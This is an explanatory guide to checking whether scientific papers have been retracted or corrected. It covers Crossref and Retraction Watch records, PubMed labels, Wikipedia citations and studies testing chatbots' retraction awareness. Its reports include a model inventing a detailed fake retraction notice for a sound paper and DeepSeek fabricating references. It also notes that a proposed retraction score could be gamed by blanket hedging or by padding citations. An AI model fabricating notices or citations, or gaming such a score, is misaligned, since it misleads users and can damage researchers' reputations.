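1. Find the paper's DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that identifies one publication. A title is a poor substitute, because a preprint and its journal version often share one. Check that the DOI really leads to the expected title and authors, since language models sometimes invent or garble these codes.

2. Query Crossref for notices about that DOI. A retraction notice normally has its own DOI, and its Crossref record has a field called "update-to" that names the paper it affects. The query should therefore look for notices that name the paper, as well as retrieving the paper's own record.

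3. Find the entry in the Retraction Watch file, which its staff update every working day. It gives the dates of the paper and the notice, the type of notice and the reasons. One of the types is "Reinstatement", so a program should read the latest entry for a paper and not stop at the first retraction.

4. Compare PubMed and the publisher's page. PubMed is the free index of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM). NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed* sets out the labels. A retracted paper has the phrase "Retraction in:" and the publication type "Retracted Publication", while "Retraction Notice" marks the notice itself. "Retracted and republished in:" leads to a corrected replacement, which is the version to cite.

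5. Confirm which version the model has read. A retrieved document may be a preprint with different numbers, or a PDF that someone saved before a correction. Its DOI, date and any watermark should match the publisher's current version. In closed-book answering there is no document to inspect, so the model should fetch the current version before it quotes a figure.

6. Repeat the check for the papers that the answer relies on indirectly. For a systematic review, these are the studies it includes.

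The sixth step matters most for the vinegar question. Searching for the DOI of the review by Castagna and colleagues may not show that one of the review's ten trials has been retracted. Cochrane now makes this check across all its reviews. It uses Retraction Watch data to tag retracted studies in its database of controlled trials, then matches them to the reviews that include them. It ignores retracted papers that a review mentions only as background or lists as excluded, because they did not contribute to the result. An affected review gets an editorial note while its authors work out how much the result changes.

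### A real record

When Crossref merged the two sets of data, it published an example from the record of a retraction notice. The notice's own DOI is 10.1177/17588359231172420, and its "update-to" field has two entries:

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| updated | 22 April 2023 | 22 April 2023 |
| DOI | 10.1177/1758835920922055 | 10.1177/17588359231172420 |
| type | retraction | retraction |
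| source | publisher | retraction-watch |
| label | Retraction | Retraction |
| record-id | (none) | 44124 |

Both entries describe the same retraction. Crossref warns that this can happen, so a program should count papers, not entries. The publisher's entry correctly names the retracted paper, but the Retraction Watch entry, at least as Crossref printed it, names the retraction notice. A program that read only the second entry would mark the notice as retracted and treat the paper as fine.

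The record doesn't give a reason, so the program has to look for one in row 44124 of the Retraction Watch file. Most rows list several reasons in alphabetical order, so the first is not necessarily the main one. Some reasons describe the notice rather than what was wrong with the paper. For example, according to Retraction Watch's user guide, "Notice – Lack of" means that the journal removed the paper from its table of contents without publishing a notice.

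A model can learn a lot from a retraction notice that gives a serious reason, such as fabricated data, but less from one that gives a mild reason, because publishers may leave out reasons on legal advice. Cochrane therefore asks its reviewers to assess every retracted study the same way, whatever reason the journal gave.

### Where the lookup fails

Finding a retraction or correction notice nearly settles a paper's status, but when a lookup finds none, the paper may still have a notice elsewhere, or may deserve one that no editor has written.

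Many notices never reach the metadata. When Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in 2023, publishers had registered about 14,000 retractions with Crossref, while Retraction Watch had 43,000, according to Information Today Europe's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. Together the two sources covered about 50,000 retractions, so a program that relied only on publishers' registrations would have missed about 36,000, and one that relied only on Retraction Watch would have missed about 7,000. Merging the data has closed much of this gap, but only for retractions that somebody has found. Some publishers have also given a notice the same DOI as the paper, or deleted the paper's metadata instead of updating it, and either practice can make an automatic search fail.

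A copy of a paper stored outside the journal's site may not show that the paper has been retracted or corrected. University repositories, for example, often hold the accepted manuscript, which is the text after peer review but before typesetting. NISO asks publishers to consider telling repositories about a retraction, but acknowledges that publishers may not know where all the copies are. A model that retrieves one of these copies should use it only to identify the paper, then look up the journal version.

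A preprint usually has its own DOI, and a journal's retraction does not automatically change the preprint's record, so a search on the preprint's DOI can show no retraction even after the journal has retracted the paper. The Retraction Watch Database includes withdrawn preprints, according to Typefi's *What is the Retraction Watch database?*, but that helps only if someone has withdrawn the preprint too.

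Older papers, theses and reports often have no DOI. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, a missing DOI can appear in the Retraction Watch file as a blank, "unavailable" or "Unavailable", and a missing PubMed number can appear as 0. If a program treats these placeholders as identifiers, it will match a sound paper without a DOI to another paper's retraction. For papers without a DOI, the program has to compare titles, authors and years, then read the notice to confirm the match.

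### Why corrections are harder to find

A corrected paper keeps its title and usually has no watermark. NISO left corrections out of its recommendations, and Crossref says the Retraction Watch data covers them less fully than retractions. Expressions of concern are also easy to miss, because publishers generally don't change the title or watermark the PDF for them either.

PubMed puts all corrections under "Erratum in:", whether the journal fixed a misspelled name or a faulty analysis, because editors do not distinguish the two consistently. The label also covers partial retractions, in which a journal withdraws a single table, image or statement. A number from a withdrawn table is no longer usable, even though PubMed does not list the paper as retracted. A model therefore has to read the correction notice itself and check whether it affects the claim being cited.

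### Problems that are public before any notice

Specialists can know about a paper's problems years before it is retracted or corrected. Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Journals seldom disclose when they learned of a problem, so nobody knows how much of the delay came after that point. A paper on the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate remained unretracted for years after doubts about its authorship became public.

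When concerns are about a single paper, the National Academies want editors to finish most reviews within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. They also want journals to look for errors themselves, for example by monitoring websites where readers post criticism. COPE asks for notices "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline because, Chescheir says, investigations vary too much in length. Andrew Grey, a researcher at the University of Auckland whose work has led to many retractions, considers COPE's guidance too vague. He wants journals to publish the notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract, and says it can currently take many months.

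The National Academies soon had to follow their own advice when some references in their report gave authors the wrong first names. They paused its release in November 2026, checked every citation, and published the report five days late, according to their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026).

Many flawed papers never receive a notice, so faster editors would solve only part of the problem. Slides for systematic reviewers on the National Academies' website illustrate this with what had happened to 172 problematic clinical trials from one research group five years after critics reported them. Reviewers who exclude only retracted trials will include many unreliable ones.

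A model can catch some of these cases by searching for published criticism. PubMed links substantive letters and commentaries to the paper they discuss, under "Comment in:". This label covers items like the letter about the vinegar trial that Heathers and his colleagues published in February 2025, seven months before the retraction. A comment is only a reason to read further, since many are supportive or wrong. But if a letter identifies impossible numbers and the authors' reply doesn't explain them, a model should lower its confidence in the paper without waiting for the editor to act.

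### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia matters here because developers train models on it and search tools retrieve it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, measured how long citations of retracted papers go unrepaired in its English edition. They matched the Retraction Watch list against links from Wikipedia articles and found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 pages, making 1,181 paper-page pairs. They then searched 824,079 revisions of those pages to date each citation and any repair, which meant removing the citation or adding a visible warning to the article's text. A warning in the reference list alone did not count.

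Of the 1,181 citations, 845 (71.6%) needed repair at some point. This is less bad than it sounds, because editors added 608 of those before the journal retracted the cited paper, when there was nothing to warn about. The other 237 are harder to excuse, because editors added them after the retraction with no warning in the text. They make up 41% of the 573 citations added after a retraction.

When the data ended in October 2024, 278 of the 845 were still unrepaired. The median time to repair was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, counted from the point when the paper was both retracted and on the page. Shi and colleagues estimated this with survival analysis, a method that also takes account of the citations nobody had yet fixed. The differences between fields were large:

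| Field | Citations | Median days to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 |

The slowest repairs were in medicine and biology, where a wrong answer can do the most harm. Wikipedia also cited 2.2% of all retracted health papers but only 0.64% of those that had not been retracted. This difference could arise because striking results attract attention from both Wikipedia's editors and critics, so it doesn't show that the editors prefer bad research.

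Editors repaired citations faster after RetractionBot, an automated program, had flagged the paper in the reference list. They were slower with papers that other researchers had cited heavily. Both findings are correlations, so they don't prove that the bot sped up repairs, though it plausibly did. The study could only find citations that included a DOI, so it probably missed others.

The decision to ignore warnings in the reference list makes the results look harsh for human readers, who can scroll down, but it suits language models better. Developers often remove reference lists when they prepare Wikipedia for training, and a search tool may give a model only the paragraph that matches the question. In either case, the model gets the claim without the bot's warning.

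Correcting a live Wikipedia page doesn't correct the copies in training data, and Cheng and colleagues found that older versions can outweigh newer ones there. But a tool with retrieval can extract the DOIs that a Wikipedia paragraph cites and run each one through the lookup before relying on the paragraph.

### What a tool should disclose

If an AI research tool advertises that it checks for retractions, its documentation should name the source of its data, since the sources differ so much, and state how often the tool refreshes that data. Crossref warns in *Retraction Watch data in Labs* that its first, experimental feed of the Retraction Watch data still responds to requests but returns out-of-date results. A tool still using that feed would miss recent retractions without showing any error.

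The documentation for Edifix, a program that checks reference lists for authors and publishers, is a useful model for AI assistants. Inera's *When does Edifix warn me about retractions and corrections (errata)* names PubMed and Crossref as the sources and explains that the program warns about every retraction they record, but about a correction only if the database entry includes a note. Users can infer that a reference with no warning may still have a correction, and that it is worth opening the publisher's page before quoting a number.

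## Testing whether a model knows what has been retracted

A chatbot that never consults a retraction database depends on what it learned in training and on whatever its search happens to return. Researchers have been testing how well this works since 2024. In one study a model mentioned no retractions in 6,510 answers, while in another the best chatbot recognised 94% of them. Much of this difference arises because "retraction awareness" covers several abilities, and each study tested a different mix. For the vinegar trial, they would look like this:

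- If a user asks whether the journal has retracted the trial, the model should recognise the retraction.
- If a user asks for a summary of the trial, the model should mention the retraction unprompted.
- If a user asks what research shows about vinegar and weight, the model should leave the trial out or label it as retracted.
- If a user asks about a vinegar trial that still stands, the model should not claim that a journal has retracted it.

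A system can have one of these abilities and completely lack another. For example, a program can recognise every retraction by always answering "retracted", or avoid all false alarms by never giving that answer.

### Recognising a retraction when asked

In a 2026 study, Thelwall tested whether three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline, could recognise retracted papers. He took 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. He gave each model the title and abstract, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

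These were among the most famous retracted papers, covered heavily in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Thelwall chose them to give the models their best chance. The rates would probably be lower for an ordinary retraction, which may leave no trace beyond a notice that few people read.

The wording of the prompt may have had the opposite effect, making the models seem to know less than they did. The instruction was to answer about each article "from its title and abstract", and many of the wrong answers included the explanation that the supplied text gave no sign of a retraction. Thelwall suggests that the models only scanned the text and did not use what they had learned in training. But they may have done so because they were following the instruction.

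The three models mostly missed the same papers. At least one model recognised 36 of the 161 retractions, compared with about 63 if their answers had been independent. All three recognised 14 of those 36. GPT OSS recognised 29, so the other two added only seven. Using a second model to check the first therefore helps much less than it sounds, probably because the models were trained on overlapping text.

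Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. Gemma identified a well-known paper on superconductivity as retracted, but attributed the retraction to fabricated data and poor reproducibility. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed the measurements, the data processing and the origin of the materials, and others had questioned the reliability of the electrical data. A user who repeated Gemma's explanation would be accusing the researchers of fabricating data, an accusation the notice did not make.

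Chatbots got higher scores in a test by Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and his colleagues. The test used papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's list of most-retracted authors. The team compiled 132 references: 50 retracted papers by Boldt, 50 of his papers that still stood, and 32 sound papers by other people called J. Boldt. They gave the list to 21 chatbots, explained that it came from an old database, and asked which papers had been retracted. *Informações erradas, acusações falsas, linguagem ambígua*, the group's conference summary (Reis, Fago and colleagues, 2025), reports that the chatbots identified 43% of the retracted papers on average. The worst chatbot found none and the best found 94%.

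The team repeated the test on seven of the chatbots three months later. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, some papers fell into a new middle category, with labels such as "worth double-checking". Metze considers these hedges useless in practice, but they can show users which papers to look up first if a chatbot hedges mainly on retracted papers rather than on everything. A test can detect this difference only if it scores hedged answers separately.

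### Mentioning a retraction unprompted

People rarely ask a chatbot whether a paper has been retracted or found unreliable. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would mention such problems unprompted. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that had been retracted or raised other reliability concerns. They asked it to rate each paper's quality on the one-to-four-star scale that the UK uses to assess university research. They repeated the request 30 times per paper and searched the resulting 6,510 reports for words such as "retract", "error" and "violation". No report mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and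 four ("world leading").

The model did not mention the retractions in a task where any human assessor would be expected to, but the prompt never asked about status, so this result doesn't show that the model was unaware of them. Recent retractions can't explain the result, because only eight of the papers had their first serious criticism after the model's training cutoff. Only about 150 of the 217 papers were straightforward retractions or withdrawals, though people sometimes wrongly describe all of them as retracted. Journals had retracted and republished some of the others, and had corrected or issued expressions of concern about some. A few had attracted criticism only on outside websites.

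In the same study, the team mistakenly gave the model the retraction notice instead of the abstract for two further papers, and the model rated them 1.01 and 1.13 stars on average. The model marked papers down severely when it had the notice, which suggests that a tool could fix much of the problem by looking up each paper and adding any retraction notice to the prompt.

The retraction notice has to be prominent, though, or a model may miss it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes uploading two copies of a retracted paper to several chatbots in 2025. One copy had no sign of the retraction, and the other had "RETRACTED" stamped across the pages. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised both copies without a warning. Software that extracts text from a PDF may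 drop a watermark or reduce it to a stray word, which a model may overlook when asked for a summary.

Thelwall and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o mini would endorse the findings of retracted papers. They extracted 61 claims, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked ten times whether each was true. The 610 answers divided as follows:

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
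| True, or likely to be true | 267 | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 58 | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 79 | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 29 | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 38 | 6.2% |
| Not established | 89 | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 43 | 7.0% |
| False | 7 | 1.1% |

Two thirds of the answers were therefore at least partly positive. That isn't an error rate, because other studies may support a claim from a retracted paper, and the team did not try to establish which of the 61 claims were true. They did identify one clear mistake, which was that the model said every time that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known species of cheetah. The species rests on a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful about health, and three of the five claims it doubted in all ten answers concerned COVID-19.

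Larger models did better in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a study of stem-cell research by Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025). The team turned the conclusions of 93 retracted papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that…?" and gave them to ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of them. Grok based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32, although the article's text also gives the total as 53 rather than 69. DeepSeek found a retracted paper only once, gave no warning, and invented references in 82 answers.

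ChatGPT and Grok therefore warned users roughly half the time without being asked about a paper's status, while GPT-4o mini never did. But the stem-cell test was easier in one respect, because Yao's team found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction". A chatbot that looked them up would often have seen the word in the title. Each question also asked for one specific study, which had been retracted. Naming that study with a warning is a good answer, so the number of retracted papers that a model "used" is not a count of failures.

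### Leaving retracted papers out of an overview

A user who asks for an overview may never check the individual papers behind it, so an unlabelled retraction does more damage there. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. Six were general chatbots and three (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) were products made for research. The team chose 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited and five that journals had retracted shortly before the study began. For each paper they asked five questions:

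1. Give an overview of publications on these keywords.
2. Give relevant articles on the topic.
3. Summarise this paper.
4. Is this paper retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

Each tool answered every question twice. The table shows how many papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, how many it included in an overview without a warning, and how many of its 75 answers changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on the second attempt.

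| Tool | All five correct (of 15) | In overview, no warning (of 15) | Changed on repeat (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, separately because it covers only medical literature. They report in their preprint that it got all five answers right for 2 of 13 papers.

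The first column is a harsh measure because one wrong answer out of five fails the whole paper. Answers that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" counted as wrong because they did not state the retraction. Scoring them this way is reasonable if the test is meant to find out whether a reader will learn the paper's status, but a tool with no fully correct set could still have given many useful answers.

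Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools. If they were a random sample, ChatGPT 5's score of 8 could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%, so its lead over Claude could easily be due to chance. A score of zero could reflect a true rate of up to about 20%. The gap between the research tools and the best chatbots is probably real, because all three research tools scored zero. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some of these products rely on their own databases and do not regularly add retractions to them.

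Another weakness of the overview results is that a tool can leave out a retracted paper simply because it never found it. The team later ran the overview questions on comparable papers that had not been retracted, and the tools found up to 90% of them, but the companies had updated the tools by then. The choice of papers also matters. One of the 15 was the 2013 PREDIMED trial of the Mediterranean diet, which *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted in 2018 and replaced with a corrected version that reached a similar conclusion. An overview that mentions this trial isn't necessarily misleading.

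*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes a similar test by journalists. In June they asked four research tools about 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the journalists repeated the test in August, it cited only five. The company may have changed other things in those two months, but this is the best evidence that a tool can fix most of the problem by using retraction databases.

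Without such data, a tool's performance depends on how much people have written about the retraction. Tay compared a retracted paper on mentorship in science, which had caused a public row, with one that a journal had retracted quietly after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticism and retraction of the mentorship paper but cited the obscure one without a warning. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which spend several minutes searching the web, identified both retractions. For the obscure paper, they relied on a single Retraction Watch post.

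Undermind, another research tool, missed the famous retraction and caught the obscure one. Tay traced this to Undermind's database, where only the obscure paper's title began with "RETRACTED". His comparison used one paper in each category, so it can't provide success rates, but it shows why testing only famous retractions can make a tool look better than it is.

Research integrity specialists McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) give two more recent examples in their October post, *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*. They asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, and it called one paper "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use, although the journal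 had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data.

These are anecdotes, and McIntosh and Agrawal do not state in the text which version of ChatGPT they used, whether it searched the web, or how many other questions they tried. But both requests were specifically for trustworthy work, and one of the retractions was nine years old, so the failure still occurred in late 2026.

### False alarms on sound papers

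A system that wrongly reports retractions can make users discard good evidence and can damage researchers' reputations. Thelwall ran by far the largest check for such errors. He asked his three models about 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, from eight journals owned by the publisher MDPI. Given the title and abstract, the models wrongly reported 28 retractions in 48,831 usable answers (0.06%). With the full text, the rate was 0.11%. About half of the answers in each run were missing or in the wrong format, so the true rates could be somewhat different.

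Some of the false alarms looked very convincing. For one sound paper, a model invented a complete retraction notice that alleged overlap with earlier publications, listed three of them, mentioned mathematical inconsistencies and cited COPE's guidelines. A notice like this is more harmful than a plain "yes" because a reader may take the details as proof that the model is reproducing a real notice.

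To check whether the models were reacting to genuine flaws in the papers, Thelwall then asked them to look for clear errors in each paper's methods. Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of the papers in every journal, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. If a model reports clear errors in nearly every paper, its assessment of a paper can't show whether an editor has retracted it.

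False alarms were far more common in Metze's test. The chatbots wrongly labelled an average of 18% of Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with 4.5% of papers by other people called J. Boldt. Reis and colleagues report that the chatbots that caught more retractions also raised more false alarms about Boldt's sound papers, with a correlation of 0.83. The most likely explanation is that many of the chatbots guessed from Boldt's name and reputation. A chatbot that flagged everything he wrote would get a perfect detection score on this list without any information about the status of individual papers.

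The other studies provide little evidence about false alarms. Yao's team included 20 sound papers, and no model called any of them retracted. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of 14% would still make no false alarms on 20 papers about one time in 20. DeepSeek's result is even weaker evidence, because it invented references for all 20 questions. Labenbacher's team did not ask the two status questions about any sound paper, though "Why is this paper retracted?" would be a good trick question when the paper still stands.

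### Current models with search

No published study seems to have systematically tested how the leading models of late 2026 handle retracted papers with web search on. The main studies cover models and tools from 2024 and 2025. The 6,510 reports that people still cite most often came from GPT-4o mini, a July 2024 model that was tested without web access.

Newer models with search probably do much better when a user asks directly about a paper's status, since a single query usually finds the answer and Tay's deep research tools could already find it in 2025. Results on news questions support this. *ai news preview*, a summary of a February 2026 study of six chatbots with search, reports that the best four correctly answered 90% to 96% of questions about same-day news.

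It is harder to predict whether the same models will mention a retraction unprompted. In the news study, the question specified what to look for. A request to summarize the vinegar trial gives the chatbot no reason to search for a retraction, so it has to check each paper routinely. McIntosh and Agrawal's examples suggest that ChatGPT doesn't always do this.

### How often a flag is right

Detection rates and false-alarm rates don't directly tell a user what to do when a chatbot flags a paper. That also depends on how common retracted papers are among those it checks. If p is the share of papers that are retracted, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

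share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Journals had retracted more than 0.2% of papers published in 2022, according to an analysis *Nature* published in December 2023. The table applies this rate, about 200 papers in 100,000, to three pairs of detection and false-alarm rates. The first combines GPT OSS's detection rate with the pooled false-alarm rate for Thelwall's three models. The second is close to the averages in Metze's test, using the false-alarm rate for other people's papers. The third is hypothetical.

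| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Retractions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.057% | 36 | 57 | 39% | 164 |
| 50% | 4.5% | 100 | 4,491 | 2% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 91% | 100 |

The system in the second row catches nearly three times as many retractions as the first, but about 98% of its flags are wrong. With 99,800 sound papers, even a false-alarm rate that sounds low produces thousands of false flags. A system that detects half of the retractions would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,000 for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

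About two thirds of the average chatbot's flags on Metze's list were right, because 38% of the papers on it were retracted. Retracted papers are much rarer in ordinary reference lists. Thelwall told Retraction Watch that a conscientious author might well paste in a list, as Metze's team did, to avoid checking each paper individually. A list of 50 typical references has about a one in ten chance of containing a retracted paper, while a chatbot with a 4.5% false-alarm rate would flag about two sound ones. The author would have to look those up and would still not know whether the other 48 were safe.

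The 0.2% rate is an average, and retraction rates vary widely. Thelwall happened to find three retracted papers among the roughly 34,000 he collected from MDPI. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) notes that the publisher Hindawi retracted about 8,000 papers in 2023 because of paper mills. It also cites an estimate that 1.5% to 2% of all papers published in 2022 closely resemble paper-mill products. If journals had retracted 5% of a literature, the system in the second row would be right about 37% of the time when it flagged a paper. A model might also flag a paper-mill product that no journal has retracted. It would then be wrong about the paper's status but right to distrust it, so a test should record these cases separately.

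### A score for retraction awareness

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for AI systems that carry out research with little human help. It is meant to stop them from getting full marks on a benchmark while relying on retracted work. For a given piece of output, let U be the number of retracted papers that it cites in support of a claim without a warning, and let C be the total number of citations that support a claim. The score is

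R = 1 − U / max(1, C)

Suppose a report cites 40 papers in support of its claims, and one of them has been retracted. The report scores 1 − 1/40 = 0.975 if it doesn't warn readers about the retraction, and 1 if it does. Citing a retracted paper as part of the history of a dispute doesn't lower the score. Anyone can compute the score from Crossref and Retraction Watch data once they have decided which citations support a claim.

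Only about 0.2% of papers are retracted, so a system that ignores retractions will still score about 0.998 out of 1 when it cites broadly. Chauhan acknowledges this and argues that the score becomes informative on contested or fraud-prone topics, where retracted papers are concentrated. A benchmark should therefore draw its questions from those topics and report a score for each one, since averaging over easy questions would hide the failures.

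The score also has flaws that harder topics won't fix. A report with no citations gets a perfect 1. So does one whose references are all invented, unless the benchmark first checks that they exist. Without that check, DeepSeek would have had a nearly perfect score on the stem-cell questions. A system could also avoid losing points by attaching "this paper may have been retracted" to every citation, because the formula doesn't penalize false alarms. Or it could reduce the effect of a bad citation by adding more good ones. With 80 supporting citations instead of 40, the same retracted paper lowers the score half as much, even if the report's main conclusion depends on it.

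Chauhan suggests that a stronger version could distinguish relying on a retracted paper from mentioning it neutrally or explaining why it should not be used. This distinction also affects how to read an earlier finding that Chauhan cites in support of the score. The three chatbots used 84 of the 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers, but many of those answers mentioned the retraction and would have lost no points.

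### What a better test would contain

A better test would start with a random sample of retracted papers and include enough obscure ones to report their results separately from those of famous ones. It would also separate papers retracted before the model's training cutoff from those retracted afterwards, because the model can learn of later retractions only through search. About 400 retracted papers would be enough to measure a detection rate to within five percentage points. Papers that journals have corrected, reinstated, or retracted and republished should form separate groups, each with its own correct answer.

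A test should pair each retracted paper with a similar sound one. *Retractions Revisited* (2026), a study of the writing style of fraudulent papers, is a good template. It paired 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 sound ones from the same journal and year, and 98% of the original pairs also matched on topic. A test of chatbots should also include sound papers by authors who have had other papers retracted, to reveal whether a model is guessing from the author's name. It also needs many more sound papers than retracted ones, because a model has to judge about 3,000 sound papers without calling any of them retracted to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

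The tester should then run the same papers through all four tasks and report the results for each task separately. The tester would ask about a paper's status in one conversation, request a summary in another and request an overview of the topic in a third, so that the direct question doesn't affect the other answers. Sound papers should go through the same tests, along with the misleading question about why the journal retracted them. Repeating each question several times would show how much the answers vary.

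Running every test with search on and off would show what search adds. When search is on, the tester should record which pages the model retrieves. If the retraction notice isn't among them, the developer needs to improve the search or add a database lookup. If the model retrieved the notice but left it out of the answer, the developer needs to change how the model uses what it reads.

The tester could put hedged answers in their own category or ask the model for the probability that each paper has been retracted. A model that gives 60% for retracted papers and 1% for sound ones is useful even if it never answers yes outright. When a model gives a reason for a retraction, the tester should compare it with the notice. Other models could probably help with this comparison. In *Retractions Revisited*, two models sorted 16,663 retraction notices by whether they described fraud, and disagreed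 on 297. Two models can agree and both be wrong, so a person should still check a sample.

The retraction databases used as the answer key are incomplete, so a model that appears to be wrong in calling a paper retracted may be right. Someone should look up each of these apparent false alarms by hand before counting it as an error. The testers should also publish the date of their database copy and the exact version of each model, so that others can repeat the test when either changes.

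## Working out what a retraction or correction does to the claim

When a model finds that a journal has retracted a paper, how much it should change its answer about the subject depends on why the journal retracted the paper and what other evidence there is. The paper's result might be worthless or as sound as before, depending on the journal's reason.

### Why journals retract papers

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counts the reasons that the Retraction Watch database gives for 46,087 retractions. Doubts about results or conclusions appear in 39.2% of them, plagiarism in 30.8%, doubts about data in 25.5% and doubts about peer review in 22.7%. The shares overlap because a retraction can have several reasons. They also depend heavily on one publisher, Hindawi, which retracted thousands of paper-mill products at once and accounts for a quarter of the total. Doubts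 about results or conclusions appear in 92% of Hindawi's retractions. Excluding Hindawi lowers the overall share with such doubts from 39.2% to about 22%.

The mix of reasons for retraction varies widely between fields. The table compares the 225 retracted papers covered in *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, the 53 in *Retracted Publications in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery* and the 151 in *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*.

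| Reason | Ear, nose and throat | Head and neck surgery | Ophthalmology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate publication | 26.7% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Plagiarism | 9.8% | 28.3% | 7.4% |
| Errors in data or methods | 12.9% | 9.4% | 22.7% |
| Fabricated or falsified data | 5.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Authorship problems | 2.7% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Missing ethics approval or consent | 4.0% | 7.5% | not listed |

The three studies sorted the reasons differently, so small differences mean little. But fabrication is the most common reason in ophthalmology and a minor one in the other two columns, so a model can't assume that a retracted paper contains false data.

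A paper with fabricated data is not evidence for or against its claim, because someone who invents data can report a success whether or not the treatment works. If a paper is retracted for duplicate publication, its result still counts once, under the original paper. Plagiarised wording doesn't affect a finding, but plagiarised data should count only in the work of the people who collected it.

Studying people without their consent seriously wrongs them, but it doesn't alter the measurements. Some researchers refuse on principle to use such results, so a model that cites those results should mention the problem. It should also check whether the notice raises doubts about the data, since a study without any paperwork may never have taken place.

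The word "misconduct" is too broad to show what a retraction does to a paper's claim. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found at least one form of misconduct in 75.3% of 381 retracted papers, but the category includes duplication and authorship problems as well as fabrication. Some notices are even less informative. Oppenlaender found 9,526 retractions at IEEE, an engineering society and large publisher, that were labeled as having notices with little or no information.

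### How much support the claim loses

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Let O be the odds that a claim is true before anyone has tested it. Each trial has a likelihood ratio r, which is how many times more likely its result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For n independent trials,

odds after the trials = O × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a journal retracts one trial for fabrication, that trial's ratio becomes 1, which divides the odds by its old ratio. The table starts from even odds and gives every trial a ratio of 3.

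| Trials favouring the claim | Odds | Probability | Odds after losing one | Probability after losing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The odds fall by a factor of three in every row, but the practical effect varies greatly between rows. If there are five good trials, a model can mention the retraction briefly and give the same answer as before. If the retracted trial was the only one, the model should begin its answer with the retraction.

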